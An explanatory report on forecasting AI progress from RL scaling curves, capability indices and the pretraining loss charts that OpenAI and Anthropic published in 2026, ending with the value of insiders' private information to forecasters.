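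The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and extended it, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the run stayed close to it up to 45,000. These extrapolations are much shorter than those in pretraining, where OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The end of an S-curve is also easy to predict if the model has already made most of its gain. With a B of 1.70, a model that has made 90% of its gain halfway through a run will have made 97% by the end.

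The ceiling is harder to estimate, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula. When the team fitted a power law to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling came out at 100%, but it fell to 74% when they started the fit at 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% from both starting points, and the run did level off near 65%. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points across three repeats of a smaller run, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise.

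### Ceilings that depend on private choices

Outsiders can't assume that the published ceiling applies to a company's model, because the ceiling depends on how the company does its RL. For example, developers usually run one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update its parameters, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

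Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. When they undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceilings stayed within the 2-point margin and the runs differed mostly in efficiency. So companies that have each worked out a good recipe may reach similar ceilings on similar problems, even if their recipes differ in detail.

Scale also raises the ceiling. Increasing the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final level. Larger batches, with more problems in each training step, had the same effect. The Scout model reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Frontier developers presumably use longer answers, larger batches and larger models, so the published ceilings are probably too low for their models.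 Small experiments can also rank methods in the wrong order, since smaller batches looked better at first and then fell behind.

For a forecaster, the formula's most serious limitation is that it holds only for a fixed base model and a fixed set of training problems. It has no term for pretraining loss, model size or the number of problems, so it can't convert a predicted loss into a predicted score. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that includes such terms to future work. They also fitted their curves to results on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on AIME rose along with the test pass rate, but they did not try to predict how far the gains would carry over to other tasks.

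### A test on other tasks

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made that attempt in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They used the first 200 training steps to fit the S-curve and a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Then they continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

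Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run that included coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The two runs shared a base model and about nine-tenths of their problems, so an outsider could hardly have known in advance which formula to use. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas are good approximations over a short stretch of training. A straight line in a company's chart is therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue at the same rate.

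The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. The same mathematics training also moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by arguing that RL mainly changes which strategies a model picks. When they compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Favouring certain strategies helps on a new task if they suit it and hurts if they don't. In the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, a model's score on a first attempt rose while the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. On a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, however, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt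 and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Training does not only narrow what a model tries, since 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used.

### The distance from public runs to frontier runs

The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took about as many GPU-hours as the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open-weight reasoning model. They estimate that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. To convert hours into operations (FLOP), a forecaster needs to know what fraction of a chip's peak speed the training uses. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% for RL, lower than the 15 to 35% it assumes for pretraining, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's RL took between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Khatri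 and colleagues used newer GB200 chips with about two and a half times the peak speed, so their largest run took roughly 4 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Frontier RL runs have been much larger than public ones since at least mid-2025. If Grok 4 used about 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, which was typical of models of that period, and the same amount for RL, its RL run was 50 to 250 times larger than the largest public one. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour, or a little over an hour after adjusting for its slower chips.

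Applying the S-curve to such a run would mean extrapolating by a factor of 50 or more, while the tests so far cover a factor of two or three. The ceiling would also come from a different base model and different problems. The study more usefully implies that gains on any fixed set of problems eventually flatten, and that a developer can use its own early results to forecast some way ahead.

### How much compute the gains cost

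In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the o1 charts to estimate how much compute RL training needs to improve performance, despite the missing labels. He judged that both compute axes span a factor of about 100. Across that range, o1's AIME score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more compute for answering, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL training. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times more compute for RL training, compared with 100 times more for answering.

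The 10,000 is a round number. A rise of 33 points over two factors of ten is 16.5 points for each, so a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute. Ord reads the o3 launch chart as showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four factors of ten, which gives about 7,400 times. Ord's other check is weaker. OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord inferred the size of GPT-5's RL run because no figure has been published.

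Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times more compute for answering to get the same benefit as one such step. RL compute would have to grow by twice as many factors of ten, which is a millionfold increase.

Companies could afford the early increases in RL because they had been spending so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and further increases raise the total almost in proportion. Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over.

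Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL supplies. A model that writes a million tokens and then learns only whether it succeeded receives at most one bit. Ord's earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that RL on long tasks yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. RL would therefore need much more compute, but that does not by itself explain a shallow slope, because a constant disadvantage shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic chart without changing its steepness. The slope would fall only if the model learned less and less from each operation as training went on, which could happen if developers kept moving to longer tasks.

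Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that using more compute for answering often seems to be the more efficient way to improve a score. It questions the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points from charts without numbers, and argues that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, a widely used earlier method. Doubling the slope would reduce the extra compute RL needs from 10,000 times to 100 times, because it halves the number of factors of ten. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably improved it since.

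The article also argues that long answers will not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small models that make such savings possible.

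Progress since Ord wrote does not settle the argument. The highest ECI score rose by 12 points between October 2025 and June 2026, so progress did not slow. But SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster in early 2026, so pretraining may have made up for weaker returns from RL.

### The ECI trend before and after reasoning models

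Forecasters can still measure how fast models improve without knowing what went into training them. Epoch AI compared the growth in ECI scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models by fitting a straight line to each group, using every model that set a record for its group on release. The line for the 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts with a jump, already nearly 5 points above the other line when o1-mini appeared.

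The 8-point difference between 6 and 14 points a year doesn't measure the effect of RL alone. Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so beyond that date the comparison is between an earlier period and a later one, and better pretraining since then also counts towards the 14 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers began to use more RL, more compute for answering and visible reasoning within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the start of the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1.

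The acceleration may also be narrower than a general index suggests. The 2026 report found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, although the data included only about a year of models from before the change.

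Forecasting from the trend requires no private data. Extending it to 1 January 2027 gives a score of about 170 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. The trend cannot be used to predict how the score would change if a company doubled its RL budget or ran out of good training problems.

### Gains at a fixed perplexity

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) measures how much ability improves over time when the base model's loss stays the same, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. OpenAI's proposal to pace AI development by capping perplexity prompted the question, because a cap would achieve less if developers could keep improving models in other ways.

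Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with known base models and ECI scores. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because the weights are public, Ivanov could run every base model on the same text, written after the models' training data ended, and adjust for their different tokenizers. A linear regression on the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' ECI scores.

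The coefficient on release date is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two companies build on equally good base models a year apart, the later finished model should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The coefficient is 52% of that rise, with an interval of 35 to 75%. On these figures, a forecaster who predicted every base model's loss perfectly and ignored everything else would miss about half of the improvement.

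The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text, which helps answer the objection that newer models look better only because their developers train them on more code. Using only one company's models changed it more, though 52% was still within the wider error range. The regression covers 19 models, and the newer ones tend to have better base models too, so it can't precisely separate the effect of being newer from the effect of a better base model.

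The 6.9 points also include the effects of longer chains of thought and of any training after pretraining besides RL. For open-weight models, that training may include distillation from a closed rival's model. Part of the yearly gain would then come from the rival's RL. The leading closed developers couldn't get that part through distillation, because they have no stronger model to copy.

Closed developers might therefore gain less at a fixed perplexity, or they might gain more because they have more compute and can pay for a wider range of RL problems. The OpenAI models in the first table allow a rough comparison. The score rose by 7.3 points from o1 to GPT-5 in less than eight months, or 11.5 points a year, and SemiAnalysis's account implies that the base model did not change. That is faster than Ivanov's estimate, but it comes from one company while it was increasing RL from a low base.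 Ivanov is unsure whether the open-weight result transfers, particularly if a cap on perplexity pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. The loss and capability figures that Jared Kaplan released for Anthropic's models in December 2026 offer a more direct test.

### An allowance for RL

A forecaster who extends the ECI trend should add nothing for RL, because the trend's 14 points a year already include it. A forecaster who starts from a recent model and predicts how far the next base model's loss will fall needs to add RL's contribution separately. Ivanov's 7 points a year is the best central value available for that, and OpenAI's 11.5 points a year suggests an upper end of about 12.

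The lower end depends on how fast RL compute can still grow. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 that RL compute could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps a year. It would then catch up with total training compute, and its growth would slow to about fourfold a year. OpenAI used about ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and the ECI score rose by 4.4 points. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, fourfold growth adds only 2.6 points a year, and any further gain would have to come from better algorithms, better training problems or longer answers. A reasonable allowance is therefore 7 points a year, with a range of about 3 to 12.

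## Checking a forecast against the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, with a proposal that companies adopt common limits on perplexity, and Anthropic replied with its own chart on December 4. The charts give forecasters real outcomes to compare with their predictions, and they are the best public evidence on frontier pretraining since the GPT-4 report. They show that OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell quickly. They also confirm that later training can greatly improve a model whose pretraining loss stays the same. But neither company published the training compute behind each loss, so outsiders can't use the charts to test a scaling law.

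### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki's release covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured the loss of each base model on the same code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss is about 0.99, GPT-4's is about 0.91, and one later model's is about 0.76.

Pachocki argues that this number is worth watching because pretraining amounts to building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, by using fewer bits for likely tokens and more for unlikely ones. Dividing the loss by ln 2, or 0.693, gives the number of bits per token that the best such encoding needs. GPT-4 would need 1.31 bits per token for OpenAI's code, and the model with a loss of 0.76 would need 1.10, so the newer model could store the same code in about a sixth less space. The typical probability it gives to the correct token is 47%, up from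 GPT-4's 40%.

### The bend in February 2026

Two days after the release, Cotra and Denain, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, published an analysis of the chart. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a date the best fit puts in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is seven times as fast.

At the slower rate, reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years (0.15/0.022), compared with just under one year at the faster rate. Starting from 0.76, the slower rate gives a forecast of 0.74 a year later and the faster rate gives 0.60, a difference larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

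The loss did not fall steadily at this slower rate, though. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period to February 2026, and then hardly changed. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which reached 0.876 in February 2025.

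Part of the flat stretch comes from counting the same base model several times. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, which fits the SemiAnalysis account that they share a base model. If that account is right, the 13 points come from far fewer than 13 pretraining runs, and the line is flat because OpenAI kept releasing products on an old base, not because new pretraining runs had stopped helping.

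Part of the steep fall only brought the loss back to a level that an earlier model had already reached. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year or so earlier. One way to allow for this is to track only the lowest loss reached by any released model. That record fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.876 in February 2025, or 0.017 a year. If the model at 0.76 came out in November 2026, the record then fell by 0.066 a year, and an earlier release would mean a faster fall. By this measure, progress became at least about four times as fast, which is still a large change but smaller than sevenfold.

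The second slope also depends on a handful of models from about nine months, so one unusual model could change it a lot. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of their fit. That was sensible because the chart places released models at their release dates and the internal model at its evaluation date. Companies usually spend months on further training and testing between pretraining and release, so an unreleased model would look ahead of the trend even if the trend had not changed.

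### Faster research or a backlog

The bend may mean that OpenAI's staff began to find better architectures, data and training algorithms faster, perhaps with help from AI models. If so, the steep line should continue or get steeper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, took the release as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. But Pachocki himself seems to expect AI's largest effect on training methods to come later. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to the discoveries, could come as early as 2027, a year after the loss began to fall quickly.

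gw, who attributes most of the jump to a backlog, criticises the METR analysis for leaving this explanation out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five to six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates of how long the largest training runs take are usually three to four months, so OpenAI had time, once it had worked through the backlog, to train progressively larger models with computing power that it had not yet put to use. gw does not treat this as established, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

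Methods whose benefits grow with scale, such as mixture-of-experts designs, make the backlog account more plausible. A company that collects these methods for two years without a successful large run sees little benefit from them. When it scales up, it gets the gains from the extra compute and the methods together.

If gw is right, the forecast should use the average rate of fall over the stall and the recovery. That average is about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, which would give 0.72 a year later instead of 0.60. The next few base models should help test the two accounts, because under the backlog account the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its old research and spare computing power. The internal model's loss is already well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the fall had not stopped by November 2026, but another planned step up in size would explain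 that too.

The backlog account is the better starting point because it explains both the flat period and the steep one with the same facts, which were public before OpenAI released its losses. Research may also have sped up somewhat. A forecaster could reasonably assign most of the probability to a fall of about 0.04 a year and keep 0.156 as the fast case.

### Possible errors in the measurement

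Toby Ord, whose estimates of RL's returns appear earlier, suggested that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Several things could distort the chart, not all in the same direction.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used a newer one, o200k, with about twice the vocabulary. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 8% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code (an invented figure). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.904 × 0.92, or 0.83, per old token. GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by 0.08, as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but the chart would show almost none of that improvement.

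If OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer, the flat period looks flatter than it was, which exaggerates the contrast with 2026. The change alone could not have produced the fall after February 2026, because GPT-4o had already adopted the new tokenizer in 2024.

The training text has also changed. Ord objects that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's test even if they had improved less at everything else. Patel and Han varied the training data in their experiments and, for the same reason, did not compare their models by loss on one fixed dataset.

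In Ivanov's work on open-weight models, the kind of text hardly mattered, which is somewhat reassuring. But that finding rests on mixtures of three datasets each. The correlations between single datasets were not always as strong, and OpenAI's chart comes from a single source of code. OpenAI's newer models may be somewhat better at that code than at text in general, but this probably accounts for only a minor part of such a large fall.

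OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, which makes each loss a less certain estimate of how well the model predicts code in general. This affects comparisons between models less, because OpenAI tested them all on the same passages, and an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. A leak of test code into the training data would do more damage. If a model had perfectly memorised a tenth of the test code, its loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.82 without the model getting any better at predicting new code. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning teams, reports that OpenAI maintains its held-out data carefully to prevent this, and nobody has produced evidence that it happened.

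### Why dates cannot replace compute

Even a perfectly measured chart of loss against date would not give a forecaster the exponent of a scaling law. To see why, let effective compute be a model's training compute multiplied by the compute multiplier for better methods, and suppose that it grows at a constant rate g, so that after t years it is C₀e^(gt). Putting this into the law L = E + AC^-α gives

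L(t) = E + (AC₀^-α)e^(-αgt)

The exponent α and the growth rate g appear in the time-dependent part only as a product. The removable loss shrinks by 21% a year if α is 0.05 and effective compute grows a hundredfold each year, and also if α is 0.10 and effective compute grows tenfold. Two companies with these values would publish identical curves, but the same proportional increase in compute would lower the logarithm of the removable loss twice as much for the second company.

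The unknown floor E adds to the difficulty. The slope of the curve at any moment is -αg(L - E), so the same fall in loss represents much more effective compute when the loss is close to the floor. The next table shows how much more, using an exponent of 1/6 from Liu and Gore's theory and four invented floors for OpenAI's code. It lists the growth rates that would produce METR's two slopes at a loss of 0.90.

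| Floor | Increase in effective compute from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 times | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 8.1 times | 1.3 times | 6.5 times |
| 0.6 | 53 times | 1.6 times | 23 times |
| 0.7 | 1,800 times | 1.9 times | 110 times |

The chart is compatible with a loss floor of either zero or 0.7, but the two imply very different growth in OpenAI's effective compute in 2026. With a floor of zero, growth was unremarkable at 2.8 times a year, slightly less than the 3 times a year that public estimates give for better methods alone, before any increase in hardware. With a floor of 0.7, effective compute was growing more than a hundredfold a year, which would be unlike anything in the public literature.

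This also makes the chart a weak test of the efficiency correction worked out earlier. Over the 3.7 years from GPT-4 to November 2026, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year compounds to about 58 times, and the range of 1.5 to 10 times a year compounds to between 4 and 5,000 times. Actual training compute probably grew too, which would raise all these figures. Even without that growth, three of the four rows are inside the range, so a loss of 0.76 is hardly evidence for or against the correction.

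The absolute loss values are no more useful for checking the forecast. The lowest loss the refitted Chinchilla formula allows is 1.82, twice GPT-4's measured loss. But the formula describes DeepMind's mixed training text, while OpenAI measured only code, which is far more repetitive than ordinary prose, so the comparison can neither confirm nor refute the formula.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are at about the same height on the chart, which doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train each one. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, its methods became ten times as efficient between the two models. If it used the same amount, its methods did not improve by this measure. Putting training FLOP on the horizontal axis, as Raschka wanted, would show how much they improved.

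Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would calculate its efficiency gain from its own records. The company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods are about 3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that the rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

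The result also depends on the scale of the comparison. If the company trained a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. Both calculations require the compute of each run and the loss curve for the older methods. OpenAI published neither, so outsiders can't convert a lower loss into a compute multiplier.

### Anthropic's curve and its capability scores

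Kaplan replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time on both. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI, to show how much loss leaves out.

*Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about that organisation, describes how Anthropic built its internal version of ECI, Epoch AI's public index. ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the models' scores. Anthropic adapted the software and added its own benchmarks. Its version uses data from about 300 models, mostly taken from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks,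 so the link between the two scales is weak and scores on them are not directly comparable.

The pairs below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post that the AI model Claude wrote. Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
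| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's private index. Ranking the OpenAI models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 both score higher. Public ECI scores support this result, since those for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are all within two points of Anthropic's.

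The pairs also test the allowance for RL, which was 7 points a year, with a range of about 3 to 12. That allowance was based mainly on Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models at fixed perplexity. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or 24 points a year. Anthropic gained 10 points across the three Sonnet models it released over the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, or 15 points a year. Both rates are above the top of the range.

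These rates are a poor guide to later years for two reasons. First, each period includes the company's first reasoning model, which brought the largest jump (15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, and 7 points from Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7). A company can make that change only once. Second, Kaplan chose the examples to show how much loss can miss, so they are probably among the clearest cases. The allowance still looks reasonable for companies that already train reasoning models, but a forecast that used it in early 2024 would have been far too low. A new post-training method could cause a similar error, which forecasters could not predict from loss.

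One pair of models can't provide a usable conversion from loss to ECI score. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01. At that rate, a base model with a loss of 0.76 would score about 178 before any reasoning training, and about 200 if reasoning training added the same 22 points as it did for o3. The public ECI trend puts the best model at only about 170 at the start of 2027. So either part of GPT-4.5's gain came from something other than lower loss, such as better training after pretraining, or each further drop in loss now adds fewer points than it did.

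Nor did anyone predict which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked in response to OpenAI's chart. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the remark beside the chart. OpenAI's published forecast of GPT-4's coding pass rates is a partial exception, but it predicted them from compute rather than from loss.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

Each company measured its losses on its own code, so a lower loss at one does not mean it has the better base model. A codebase full of configuration files and repeated patterns is easier to predict than one full of new algorithms. The two companies also use different tokenizers, and in the GPT-4o example, an 8% difference in token count was enough to change the loss by 0.07.

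The test format and the mix of training data also affect the loss. A model that can see the previous 100,000 tokens of a codebase will predict the next line better than one that can see only 1,000, because the earlier code contains the programmers' names and habits. According to oaoage, Anthropic lists training design and evaluation format among the things that can change the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

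According to oaoage, Anthropic says outsiders can compare only the slopes, but even these can mislead. A tokenizer that makes each token 10% longer raises the loss per token by about 10% and makes the slope about 10% steeper. The floor has a larger effect. Suppose both companies have models of identical quality, but the removable loss is 0.30 on one company's code and 0.15 on the other's. If both halve it in a year, one curve falls by 0.15 and the other by 0.075, although the companies made the same progress.

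The date of a bend is safer to compare than the size of a slope, because neither the tokenizer nor the difficulty of the code affects the date as long as the company uses the same test throughout. Outsiders can make better comparisons only by running models on a common text, as Ivanov did, and they can't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's base models.

### Why capability indices did not bend at the same time

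OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, almost two years after the first of two public capability indices sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take a person, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in both months. After the loss began to fall quickly, the ECI trend for reasoning models stayed on roughly the same straight line up to June.

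The earlier acceleration is easy to explain. Epoch AI links it to more RL and more compute used when answering, and neither changes a base model's loss.

Several causes could explain the missing bend in 2026, and they probably work together. One is that any company can set the ECI record, while the loss curve covers only OpenAI. Other companies could keep raising the record while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled, and its recovery would affect the record only if OpenAI overtook them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the ECI data.

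Better pretraining may also have offset the weaker returns from RL that Ord expected, which would have kept the ECI on its earlier trend instead of raising it above that trend. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that pretraining will keep improving at about its recent pace, and scores would fall below the trend if losses went flat again, as they did from 2023 to 2025.

Timing is the simplest explanation. The index data end in June 2026, about four months after the bend. GPT-5.5 had only brought OpenAI's loss back to the level of GPT-4.5. The drop to 0.76 came later, so most of the drop's effect on capability scores would not yet have appeared in the index.

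## Estimating how much private data would improve a forecast

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can see the compute figures, failed runs and RL curves that published loss charts leave out. One well-connected outsider estimates that this knowledge is worth about two and a half months of foresight. Two episodes allow a rough test of that estimate: the slowdown that company staff described to reporters in late 2024, and an investigation that METR carried out inside Anthropic in 2026. In both, outsiders could see roughly how fast models were improving but not why, which they would need to know to judge how far ahead they could safely extend the trend.

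### The two-and-a-half-month estimate

The estimate comes from *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Buck, who drafted the post, imagines choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with all the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise know n months later. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers, but this was not a proper survey, and Buck is not very sure of the number.

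Buck often talks to company researchers and hears rumours, some of which seem to be leaks of important secrets. The 2.5 months is therefore the gap between an employee and an unusually well-informed outsider, and someone who relies on published papers is further behind. The estimate also covers everything that might help make AI go well, not just forecasts. Buck thinks the most valuable things employees learn about are safety methods, such as how a company trains a model's character. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second, and technical secrets about architecture and algorithms last.

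Buck ranks technical secrets so low because most of them make little difference to safety and companies don't seem to have many that matter. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Anyone can study these open-weight models. Buck and Anders add that the models probably learned a lot from the outputs of closed models, so their developers' methods may be further behind than the scores suggest. Employees also know much less about rival companies than about their own, where some work is still closed to them. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive.

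Three past secrets would have been worth having:

| What insiders knew | How long before the public |
|---|---|
| How to balance model size and training text, as in the Chinchilla paper | Some time before DeepMind published it (OpenAI and Anthropic staff) |
| How capable GPT-4 was | About 7 months, from the end of pretraining to release |
| That RL on chains of thought worked, as in o1 | About 10 months |

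Early access to o1 would have helped a forecaster far more than early access to the Chinchilla result. The Chinchilla result matters a great deal to a company dividing its budget, but in the trillion-parameter example used earlier, following the 2020 advice instead raised the predicted loss by only 0.04. The ECI score of o1 was 14 points above GPT-4o's, which no forecast based on loss could have shown. The ten months may overstate the lead, though, because they are counted from November 2023, when OpenAI already had Q-star, the project that led to o1. An employee who knew about Q-star then did not necessarily know how well o1 would do.

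Buck's estimate is much shorter than seven or ten months because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic held back its model Mythos but still published evaluation results a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders also misjudge the technology. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected.

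In a one-year forecast, 2.5 months of foresight would leave 9.5 months to predict. That would cut the error by about a fifth if errors grow in proportion to the time ahead, and by about a tenth if they grow with the square root of that time, as in a random walk. On the public trend for reasoning models, ECI rises about 3 points in 2.5 months, while the 90% interval for the next record-setting model at the start of 2027 is 10 points wide, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

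This calculation assumes steady progress, but Buck and Anders warn that the gap may widen just when information matters most. A company whose AI models were speeding up its research might become confident of its lead, feel less pressure to release them, and use much stronger models internally than it sold. Companies also increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents, which show less about the underlying model than direct access does. And if progress speeds up, two months of information covers more of it. Regulation works in the opposite direction. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

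### The reported slowdown of late 2024

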